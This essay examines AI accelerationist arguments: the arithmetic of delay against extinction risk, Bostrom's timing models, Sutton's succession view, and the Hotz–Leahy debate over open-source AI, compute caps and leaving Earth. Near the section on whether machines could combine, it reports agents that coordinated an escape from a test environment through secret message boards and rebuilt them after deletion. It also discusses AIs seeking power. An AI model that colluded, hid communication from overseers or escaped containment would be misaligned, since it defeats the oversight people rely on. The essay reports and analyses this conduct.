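"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October of the same year, is more combative. Andreessen lists Beff Jezos among its patron saints. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when a blocked AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Leaving aside the accusation of murder, we can use arithmetic to test the claim that slowing AI will cause deaths.

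About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent 10 percent of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so an extra 0.073 percentage points of risk that everyone dies would also cost 6 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.073 points, for example from 5 percent to 4.927 percent. In general,

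Δp = f × D / N

where Δp is the break-even reduction in risk, f is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, D is the number of deaths a year and N is the world's population.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.073 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
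| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |

Six million deaths from a year's delay would be terrible, but a small gain in safety would justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent should accept the delay if it removes about one-seventieth of that risk. But anyone who puts the risk below 0.073 percent should refuse, because even eliminating it entirely would not make up for the deaths.

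The calculation assumes that AI would start saving these lives as soon as it arrived, so that a year's delay postpones the whole benefit by a year. It also assumes that only the restricted AI could save them. This is doubtful, because a limit on superintelligence could leave researchers free to design drugs with narrower systems. The right value for f is the share of deaths that only the restricted systems would prevent, and nobody knows what it is.

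The calculation also treats all deaths alike, though most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of the 6 million another ten years, the delay would take away 60 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, so the break-even figure falls to 0.018 points. But if AI could abolish ageing, people who died waiting would lose as many years of life as people who died in a catastrophe. The original formula would then apply again, probably with a value of f near the bottom of the table.

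Counting future people changes the result even more. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, another 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years. Including them lowers the break-even figure for the 10 percent case to about 0.004 points.

Finally, delay is justified only if it makes AI safer. If it just lets a more reckless developer take the lead, more people die and AI becomes riskier.

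### What the formal models add

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, considers AI's effect on wealth before its effect on health. He supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year that people use it. (He says he made up the risk figures for illustration.) Under these assumptions, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

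How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. On one standard assumption, in which doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are, they should keep the AI running for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra money shrinks somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should switch the AI off immediately on either assumption.

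These results weaken the case for accelerating AI mainly to make people richer. But Jones adds that if AI also lengthens lives, large risks of extinction can become worth taking, because people are then trading one risk of death against another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this exception in detail. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of extinction, so his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised many readers. In it, he rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

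He counts only people who are alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, then launching it lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

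This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting while researchers reduce the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these answers for his basic model:

| How fast safety work reduces the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| By 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 16 years |
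| By 50% a year | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |

The waits before launch grow longer if people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent, a 50 percent risk that nobody can reduce becomes a reason never to launch.

One simplification makes short delays look much too costly. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom's model assigns everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The best delay in his basic model is

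t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, his death rate gives eight months. The real death rate of about 0.75 percent gives eleven years, or slightly less once we allow for today's population growing older while it waits. So even on Bostrom's own terms, which ignore future generations, a delay of several years could often be worthwhile.

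Bostrom's practical advice is also more cautious than the 97 percent figure suggests. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He would therefore move quickly until that system exists, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before using it widely. Andreessen's manifesto does not allow for such a pause. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up its lead, though he admits that the lead is now only a few months. He worries that a government moratorium could drive the work into military programmes or become permanent.

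Bostrom's argument appalled the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to much of his earlier work. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

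Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work and that his models imply no particular policy. But the objection about consent is hard to answer, because the models only add up years of life. One reader noticed that, under these models, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain would also be acceptable if the survivors then lived for 1,400 years.

The same kind of accounting can favour caution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, and giving no weight to future generations, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national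 output every year is justified in most of his scenarios. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Accelerationists who worry about the harm done by delay have good reason to support this spending, since safety research need not slow AI development.

### Making way for machines

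Andreessen and Bostrom want AI for the sake of people, but some other accelerationists would accept a future without people. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land, whose work gave accelerationism much of its vocabulary, described capitalism as a force that was remaking society for its own ends and would eventually produce machine intelligence. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in "Meltdown" (1994), and he saw no reason to resist.

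Richard Sutton makes a gentler case. Sutton, a computer scientist in Canada, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for handing over to AI instead of fighting it. In 2025 he gave Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and in the long run the most intelligent beings will gain most of the power. He suggested that we could think of these machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

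Each of Sutton's steps is a prediction, so even if they are all right, they don't show that we should welcome the result. The comparison with offspring is meant to give us a reason to welcome it, since most parents are glad that their children will outlive them. But parents pass on much of what they care about, and they don't expect their children to kill them. Because the alignment problem is unsolved, we don't know whether an AI would adopt any of its makers' values.

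It also matters whether the successors would be conscious. The founders' post asserts without evidence that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, and that unconscious "zombie" machines would lose out in competition. Stockfish beats every human at chess without any sign of having experiences, so an unconscious system can outcompete conscious ones at some things. If the same is true of running a civilisation, machines could spread through the galaxy without experiencing anything.

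Accelerationists disagree about moving beyond humanity. The founders of e/acc wrote that it has no particular allegiance to biology, but they attributed the wish to move beyond humanity only to "parts" of the movement, including Verdon. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* denies that Verdon would be happy for AI to kill everyone, reporting that he does not expect this to happen because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That reason may show that he does not want this outcome, but it does not show that the outcome is unlikely. Andreessen's manifesto calls for 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets, and describes AI as something people will own and control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network who favours speeding up defensive technology in particular, also wants humans to stay in charge.

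The humanitarian argument for faster AI is hard to reconcile with the case for succession. An accelerationist who thinks it is close to murder to let 6 million people die by waiting needs a very good defence for a plan that accepts the end of all 8.2 billion.

### Can anyone stop it?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work, give a fuller defence of Sutton's belief that AI will arrive whatever we do. In an essay that year, "The Future of AI Is Already Written", they argued that people discover technologies in an order they do not choose. Societies that had no contact have often developed along similar lines. For example, when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had cities, markets, irrigation and a bureaucracy. The founders conclude that full automation is coming and that we can only decide whether to speed it up.

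There is good evidence for part of this. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and if neither had invented it, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. A single company or country will not prevent AI discoveries by giving up its own research.

But governments acting together have held back several technologies that people knew how to develop. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries then banned human cloning. Thirty years later, no case has been confirmed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and China imprisoned him. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Governments also phased out the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, even though they were profitable.

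None of these is a close match for AI. Human cloning promised little profit, and manufacturers could replace the refrigerants with other chemicals. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they gave their owners a large military advantage, but governments limited their spread only after several countries had built them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. These cases show that people can sometimes restrain a useful technology, but it is still reasonable to doubt that anyone could restrain AI for long.

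The claim of inevitability also fits badly with the argument that delay causes deaths. If no law can slow AI down, regulation can't cause 6 million deaths a year by delaying it. Mechanize's founders could answer that governments can change the date of full automation but cannot prevent it. But then the date is still worth arguing about, because a decade's delay would give researchers ten more years to work on alignment.

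## Would giving everyone powerful AI stop anyone from dominating?

Hotz also expects AI to keep advancing. He told Leahy that political decisions might change the speed a little, but only a war or a similar disaster would reverse the trend. He thinks people can still decide who gets the new power, and he wants it spread so widely that nobody with a superintelligence can dominate everyone else.

### The farmer and the chickens

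Hotz opened the debate with the example of a chicken farm. One farmer controls many chickens because he is more intelligent than they are. Size doesn't explain his control, since cattle farmers control animals much larger than themselves. Hotz thinks that if only one organisation had a superintelligence, it would control the rest of us in the same way.

He then argues that people do not share each other's interests and mostly team up to gain at someone else's expense, so anyone with a large enough lead in intelligence will use it against the rest. But someone with their own superintelligence is no longer so far behind. On this view, the danger comes from unequal access rather than from intelligence itself, and a government that reserves the technology for trusted organisations creates the danger it wants to prevent.

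Leahy accepted the farm analogy but cast superintelligences as the farmers and people as the chickens. By default, he said, superintelligences would fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people. On this analogy, adding more superintelligences would not help people, just as a second farmer next door does not help a chicken. Leahy also mentioned what happened to horses once people no longer needed them for transport. (The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.) Hotz's conclusion therefore follows only if each superintelligence acts on behalf of a person.

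Hotz does not claim that a balance of power would be peaceful. Leahy asked him whether the average person is more afraid in America or in Somalia, where the state is weak and weapons are easy to buy. Hotz agreed that Somalia is more frightening, but said that people there at least have a chance against an enemy, while he would have none against the FBI. He would rather worry about a neighbour's rocket launcher than live under a tyranny. Other people may prefer to be safe, and for them a chance to defend themselves is little reason to spread the technology.

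### Publish everything and cap the largest owners

Hotz's main remedy is open-source AI. He wants everyone to own an AI that works for them. At first it would do modest jobs, such as catching spam written to target one person, which he says Google's filter cannot recognise. Later it would warn its owner when other people's AIs were trying to manipulate them.

Leahy asked Hotz to imagine that the two of them had discovered a far better AI algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would immediately post it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because otherwise federal agents would take it and the worst people would have it to themselves.

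His ceiling of 51 percent of the world's compute, or perhaps 20 percent, is for owners who grow too large anyway, but he would also apply it to single training runs. He preferred this to Leahy's temporary limit on the total computation in a training run, which he thought was far too low. Models like GPT-4 did not scare him, because they mostly repeated what people had already written. He said he would start to worry when someone could repeat in 24 hours all the computation that human brains have done in two million years.

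The ceiling is itself a demanding regulation. A regulator would have to know how much compute exists in the world and who controls it, including through subsidiaries and rented machines. No country could do this alone. Hotz could rightly reply that watching a few giant owners is much less intrusive than watching everyone, but somebody would still have to inspect data centres in countries that might not want inspectors.

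A ceiling set as a percentage of the world's compute also rises as the total grows. An organisation limited to 20 percent can legally train a dangerous system once the world has five times the compute needed to train it.

Better software creates another difficulty, because it gets more out of the same chips. Suppose one organisation's software is k times as efficient as everyone else's. It matches the rest of the world combined when its share of the chips reaches

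s = 1 / (k + 1)

Hotz told Leahy that a tenfold improvement from a new algorithm was believable, but that it would not greatly shift the balance of power. With a tenfold advantage, however, an organisation would need only 9 percent of the world's chips to match everyone else combined. At Hotz's ceiling of 20 percent, it would have 71 percent of the world's effective computing power. His ceiling can therefore work only if discoveries spread quickly.

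Leahy objected that the ceiling depends on everyone having the same software, while the large laboratories know many tricks that open-source developers do not. Hotz answered that perhaps the law should force the laboratories to publish their tricks, which would interfere with private companies much more than most of the AI laws he opposes.

### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar case in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He proposes that each person have an agent that pursues that person's goals, and that the agents compete with and check one another.

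He imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do now, when one side can often afford better representation. He expects the same in computer security. A person with the only superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the superintelligences would help repair every system.

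The comparison with lawyers makes the idea look easier than it is, because a court already has a judge whom neither side controls and police who will enforce the judgment. Two superintelligences in a dispute outside court would have no such judge unless people had built an institution strong enough to overrule both.

Zuckerberg also differs from Hotz over the state. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair important systems before the public gets them. He says the people who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources than the criminals. Those people include the FBI, whose power worries Hotz. Zuckerberg wants the balance of power to favour individuals, but he also relies on the authorities having more compute and sometimes better models than individuals. It is hard to see how both could be true when the authorities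 are the threat.

The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Newton's more important objection was that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the systems, when recent incidents raise the question of whether anyone can control them.

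Hotz and Zuckerberg both depend on four assumptions:

- Different owners have AIs of roughly similar ability.
- Defending against an AI costs no more than attacking with one.
- Each AI takes its owner's side.
- The AIs do not combine against people.

### How equal would the owners be?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the gap between the best open and closed models roughly measures how far the public is behind. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, compared them on an index combining many tests of ability. Between January and May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. The difference was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

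Open models lag further behind closed ones in computer security, where the gap may matter most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

These figures support Hotz, since a few months is a short lead by the standards of most industries. But they leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them. They also compare the abilities of individual models, not how many copies an owner can run. A person with one computer and a company with a hundred thousand chips may have the same model, but the company can run far more copies on a problem.

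A few months' lead matters more if whoever has it can do a lot in that time. Hotz thinks, from his experience running companies, that even a great discovery takes years to turn into a working product. Leahy asked him to imagine a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a small, cheap machine. Its owner could run a thousand copies, and these could make the software several times more efficient, which would allow many more copies. The lead would then grow while everyone else was catching up.

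Zuckerberg admits that this could ruin the balance. In his example, an AI that improves itself gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. By the formula above, its owner would need only about 1 percent of the world's compute to match everyone else. He hopes several laboratories will reach this stage together. He also wants companies such as Meta to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while using most of their machines for people's own goals. Each company would then have to let its AI improve itself more slowly than it could, though he says a company that devotes too little to self-improvement falls behind.

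### Is defence as cheap as attack?

The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking easier than defending. Hotz gave encryption as an example of a technology that favours the defender. Adding one digit to a binary key takes very little extra work but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-digit key is practically impossible to guess. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, because a city has no practical way to survive one. Hotz thought it was unclear whether AI would be more like encryption or nuclear weapons.

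He was more confident about computer security. He said that a single AI a hundred times cleverer than today's could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's network of data centres, but that the attack would fail if Microsoft had an equally powerful AI that had mathematically proved its security rules sound.

He may be right in the long run and wrong about the years before it. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides get better tools, attackers may benefit first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender have equally good tools that find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. The attacker succeeds with probability

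1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^20

| Chance that the tool finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Both sides always have equally good tools, but security gets much worse before it gets better. The model assumes that each side finds flaws independently. If both used the same AI and it always found the same flaws, the defender would find every flaw the attacker found, which is a point in Zuckerberg's favour.

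The model also assumes that flaws are repaired instantly, which favours the defender too much. At the final of a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software but repaired only 68 percent. Owners must then install each repair. Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

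AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Platformer reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected defenders first and that Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. This is sensible, but it works only while everyone else has to wait. If a model is open from the first day, attackers get it at the same time as hospitals. The lag of six or seven months that worries Hotz therefore also gives defenders time to fix their systems.

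Zuckerberg predicts that AI will make most of the world's software provably secure. That would give defenders the advantage against attacks on software, but not necessarily against fraud or attacks on people's bodies. The evidence so far does not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, and the answer probably differs between a company with a security team and a town council running ten-year-old machines.

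### A weapon that anyone could build

In his hardest case for Hotz, Leahy asked whether Hotz would still distribute power widely if a person in a kitchen could use pliers and tape to make an unstoppable weapon that would destroy everything. Leahy did not claim that such a weapon exists.

Hotz replied that in such a world we would be dead no matter what we did. Leahy thought this gave up too early. He said Hotz was choosing the best policy for a world where defence works and ignoring policies that might save people in a world where it does not. If a billion people could build the weapon and one in a hundred million of them would use it in a given year, that would be about ten people a year. If only a hundred people could build it, the chance of anyone using it in a given year would, at the same rate, be about one in a million.

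That comparison assumes that the hundred are no more dangerous than anyone else, which Hotz would dispute. He told Leahy that federal agents had killed far more people than all serial killers combined, and Leahy agreed. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, similarly argues that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

Hotz also objected that AI is not a doomsday weapon, because it could cure diseases and help people settle the galaxy. Leahy answered that a general-purpose AI could find the weapon if one is possible. Hotz then accepted that humanity will eventually discover a doomsday device and that AI will bring the day closer. After this concession he can defend wide access only by claiming that restriction would be worse, and that is what he did. (Some proposals for an international limit would ban new open-weight models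 for the reason Leahy gave.)

Biology is the closest real example of defense being harder than attack, because a single escaped pathogen can mean vaccinating billions of people. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it isn't profitable. He favors controlling the physical materials, approving treatments faster, and adjusting the policy if harmful cases appear.

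A few people have wanted to commit mass killings without being paid. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1993 it had sprayed anthrax over part of the city, but nobody fell ill because its members had used a harmless strain. That attack failed because they lacked expertise, which a personal superintelligence is largely meant to provide. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with an engineered pandemic or another irreversible harm. Adjusting the policy after harmful cases appear is a reasonable plan for small attacks, but the first case might be a pandemic.

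### Would the machines take their owners' side?

If AI systems have aims of their own, distributing them widely creates many new nonhuman powers. Leahy expects a powerful system to seek more power whatever its final aim, much as a chess program designed only to win will still value a queen over a pawn because a queen can do more.

Hotz first answered that people want power because evolution made their ancestors fight for it, and AI has no such history. He soon withdrew this and agreed that a strong optimiser would seek power. But he said other powerful AIs would stop it from getting any, just as other people stop him.

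Hotz plans to treat his own AI as an equal, set it free and hope for the best. He thinks it would have no reason to kill someone who wasn't holding it back. Leahy answered that a person still takes up space and needs food, and that the AI would not care how kindly its owner had treated it unless someone had solved the technical problem of making it care. Hotz's position is consistent, as Leahy said, but it changes the purpose of the balance of power, because a free AI that tolerates its former owner does not give that person any power over anyone else.

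Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people trust AI agents with their private affairs, the companies must have solved alignment, because people will not trust an agent that works against them. But billions of people have used products that were bad for some of them. Platformer notes that New Mexico has declared Meta a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Using an agent for years to plan meals and answer letters also teaches people little about what it would do if it could take control of something important.

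### Could the machines combine?

Hotz's argument does not depend on every AI being good. He expects AIs to be as inconsistent as people, and to pull society in so many directions that no single plan could win. He joked that if the liberals' AIs decided to destroy humanity, the conservatives' AIs would strongly oppose it.

Leahy answered that the AIs could harm people without agreeing on a plan to do so. They could each do something different and still leave no room for us. Something comparable happened in the late eighteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria, which distrusted one another, kept their power in balance by dividing Poland among themselves until none of it was left. The balance protected those three powers but not Poland, which was too weak to help maintain it.

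The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of AI agents working together without permission. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents had set up secret message boards and used them to coordinate their escape from the test environment. When OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones. OpenAI has since promised to isolate its test environments better and to monitor all its agents.

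Hotz could fairly say that this did not test his idea, because the agents all came from one company and had no opposing owners to keep them apart. Zuckerberg adds that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair the damage, so the victim defended itself with the kind of tool that he and Hotz want everyone to have.

Still, the agents kept cooperating after OpenAI tried to stop them. Hotz assumes that agents will have different aims because they have different owners. But a few companies train the leading models, and millions of agents may be copies of the same model, with the same faults. Zuckerberg sees this problem and wants several laboratories to produce models with different values. That would help, but the check on AI would then depend on a handful of laboratories, and Hotz distrusts most of them.

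### Defences first

Vitalik Buterin shares Hotz's fear of concentrated power but thinks wide access is not enough. In 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). It introduced d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin would favour technologies that protect people without giving anyone more control over them.

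Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease in wastewater, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and better tools for judging claims online. An air filter removes a virus even if nobody knows who released it, and owning one doesn't make a criminal more dangerous. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings already filter their air and 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket sensor detects the virus.

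Buterin argues that spreading AI without such defences would lead to the domination Hotz wanted to avoid. Where attacking is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and sooner or later someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge for good. He adds that approaches like Hotz's offer no good solution if AIs as a group become more powerful than people as a group.

Buterin was most convinced by the objection that air filters and provably secure software might take decades to spread, while some researchers expected superintelligence within about six years. If those researchers were right, he would begin with legal liability. One of his suggestions is to make the owners of equipment pay if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have had a strong reason to secure its systems beforehand, but it might also have had to pay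 for harm that began at OpenAI.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one company's machines while letting another's run.

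This design answers part of Hotz's objection to a pause, because the people who control it could not easily use it to favour themselves. It would not affect home computers either. But a country that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out, and might then own most of the world's working compute during a pause.

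## What is the argument for leaving Earth with a superintelligence?

Hotz proposes wide access to AI for people who stay on Earth, but he would leave if he could. About 23 minutes into his debate with Leahy, he said that if he had an AGI in his closet, he would have it build him a spaceship. He would leave Earth as close to the speed of light as possible, with a big shield behind him to block all communication. When Leahy said people would miss him, Hotz replied that everyone should leave too, and that humanity was probably going to blow itself up.

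Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. Human engineers can't build a ship like that, so Hotz presumably had something closer to a superintelligence in mind. He spent less than a minute on the remark, and his reasons for it are scattered through the rest of the debate and his other statements.

### Somalia and the zoo

The remark came out of the exchange about Somalia. Leahy asked Hotz why he did not live there if he preferred its dangers to a tyranny. Hotz said he knew people who had done it, but it was psychologically very hard and he was too weak. He compared himself to a tiger that could live in a comfortable zoo or hunt in the wild. He said most tigers would take the free meat and give up their nature by doing so. At the extreme, the most attractive country would be one that "wireheads" its citizens, acting directly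 on their brains so that they feel happy and safe whatever is being done to them.

His more practical reason was that he had a better chance of escaping from America, because he was more likely to get the AI and the ship there. If both countries were going to stay as they were, he might choose Somalia.

Leahy asked about tigers who disliked the wild and agreed to build a zoo together. Hotz didn't object to that, but said zoos don't come about that way. Leahy also accepted that people could separate completely and live by their own values, if that turned out best. Later in the debate, he hoped that people could at least prevent a doomsday weapon until everyone had scattered at the speed of light. He therefore doesn't object to leaving itself, but doubts that anyone will have a superintelligence that obeys them to leave with.

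### A household that needs nobody

The ship is an extreme version of a plan that Hotz posted on his blog two years earlier. In *Individual Sovereignty* (geohot, 2021), he complained that people who claim to be sovereign individuals almost always depend on others for food and clothes, and he thought most countries fail the same test. He also expected any attempt to reform a culture by founding better institutions to fail in the long run, because bureaucrats take over the institutions, as he thought had happened to his old high school.

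So he looked for a method that earlier generations could not have tried, and chose technology. Machines would give a household a comfortable modern life without regular bills, because he believed society traps people through those bills. He thought this would be harder to achieve than self-driving cars and was perhaps twenty years away.

In the same post, Hotz harshly criticized the idea of moving somewhere remote. He called seasteading, or founding new communities at sea, a "perpetual failure" because life on the water is awful and comfortable ships depend heavily on the land. He said that people who dream of Mars would balk at living at the North Pole, where they could at least breathe the air, and that most would find even Albert, Kansas, inhospitable because the nearest food is a 22-minute drive away.

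The two plans fit together. If a machine could supply a household with everything it needs, it could do much the same for a ship, and remote life would no longer be miserable. But police can still raid a self-sufficient house in Kansas, and Hotz complained to Leahy that America taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. The ship would take him beyond the reach of both the police and the tax collectors.

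The shield is also meant to protect Hotz from being manipulated by messages from Earth. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI would eventually produce a video feed that people could not look away from, and that a vastly more intelligent agent could manipulate a person completely. If he is right, a message could be as dangerous to him as a physical attack.

His later statements are less enthusiastic about the technology. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an interview from that June, he called AGI a meaningless buzzword. He had told Fridman two years earlier that he disliked the term, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. He also said that companies have to spend exponentially more money for steady gains, and that open models are not far behind the leaders. If so, one person is less likely to be the only one with such a machine.

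In June 2026 Hotz published a blog post called "The Doom Justifies the Valuation". Commenters on frontpage, a mirror of a programmers' forum, took him to mean that AI companies frighten the public to raise their valuations. He could believe this and still want to leave Earth, because the argument for leaving includes no date for the arrival of superintelligence. But if he now thinks a catastrophe is less likely, he has one fewer reason to leave.

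### The argument in steps

The exit argument is the claim that the owner of a superintelligence could and should leave Earth, out of reach of governments and other people. Hotz never set it out formally, but he seems to need six premises:

1. Rule by other people is tyranny, even when it keeps everyone safe and comfortable. (Moral)
2. Nobody can reform it from within. (Factual)
3. A superintelligence would do what its owner asked. (Factual)
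4. It could build a ship that would carry its owner away and keep them alive. (Factual)
5. Nobody could stop the ship or follow it. (Factual)
6. A life apart from the rest of humanity is worth having. (Moral)

Leahy rejects the third premise, and the fourth and fifth depend mostly on engineering and physics. Hotz himself gave a reason to doubt the fourth when he told Fridman that nobody has built a machine that can reproduce, because a robot would have to carry a factory for its own microchips. A ship that never returns to port would also need such a factory.

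Even if all six premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A father might be happier living alone on an island, but it would still be wrong for him to abandon his children. The argument therefore needs a seventh premise, that the owner would not seriously wrong anyone by leaving. Hotz didn't defend this premise, and it is the hardest of the moral premises to establish.

### Is rule by others always tyranny?

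Taken literally, the first premise is too strong even for Hotz, who conceded to Leahy that governments solve some problems to everyone's benefit. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a better version in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. The tiger in the zoo has the same problem, because its comfort depends entirely on its keepers' goodwill, even if they never hurt it.

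But Pettit thinks that laws do not dominate people who have real control over them, for instance through elections and courts. Hotz answers with the second premise, that voters have no real control. His blog post quotes Curtis Yarvin, an American critic of democracy who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, on his claim that universities and newspapers teach voters what to want. On this view, those institutions hold the power that voters appear to have.

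People have sometimes taken powers away from a government without leaving the country. The United States ended military conscription in 1973, after a campaign in which libertarians such as the economist Milton Friedman played a large part. Congress began deregulating the airlines in 1978, and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board that Stigler had criticised. Hotz's argument would be stronger if he said that reform will become impossible once a government has a superintelligence and its citizens do not. That is a serious worry, but it concerns a possible future government and would not justify calling the present one a tyranny.

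Pettit's test would also be hard to pass aboard the ship, because the owner would depend on the machine for air, food and every repair, with nobody else to turn to if it changed its mind. In his post, geohot asks where a supposedly sovereign person's food comes from, and by that standard the owner would not be sovereign.

An AI that Hotz had set free, as he plans to do, might not want to build a ship, or might want to go somewhere else. If he ordered it to build one anyway, he would be escaping other people's rule by ruling another mind. (This matters less if the machine has no experiences or wishes of its own, but in that case there would be little sense in setting it free.)

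### Would it be a good life?

Whether a life apart is worth having depends largely on the person. Some monks and lone sailors have chosen long isolation and valued it, and a ship could carry family or friends. Such a life could be worth having for Hotz even if nobody else wanted it. But his advice was for everyone, and most people would lose much of what they care about by following it.

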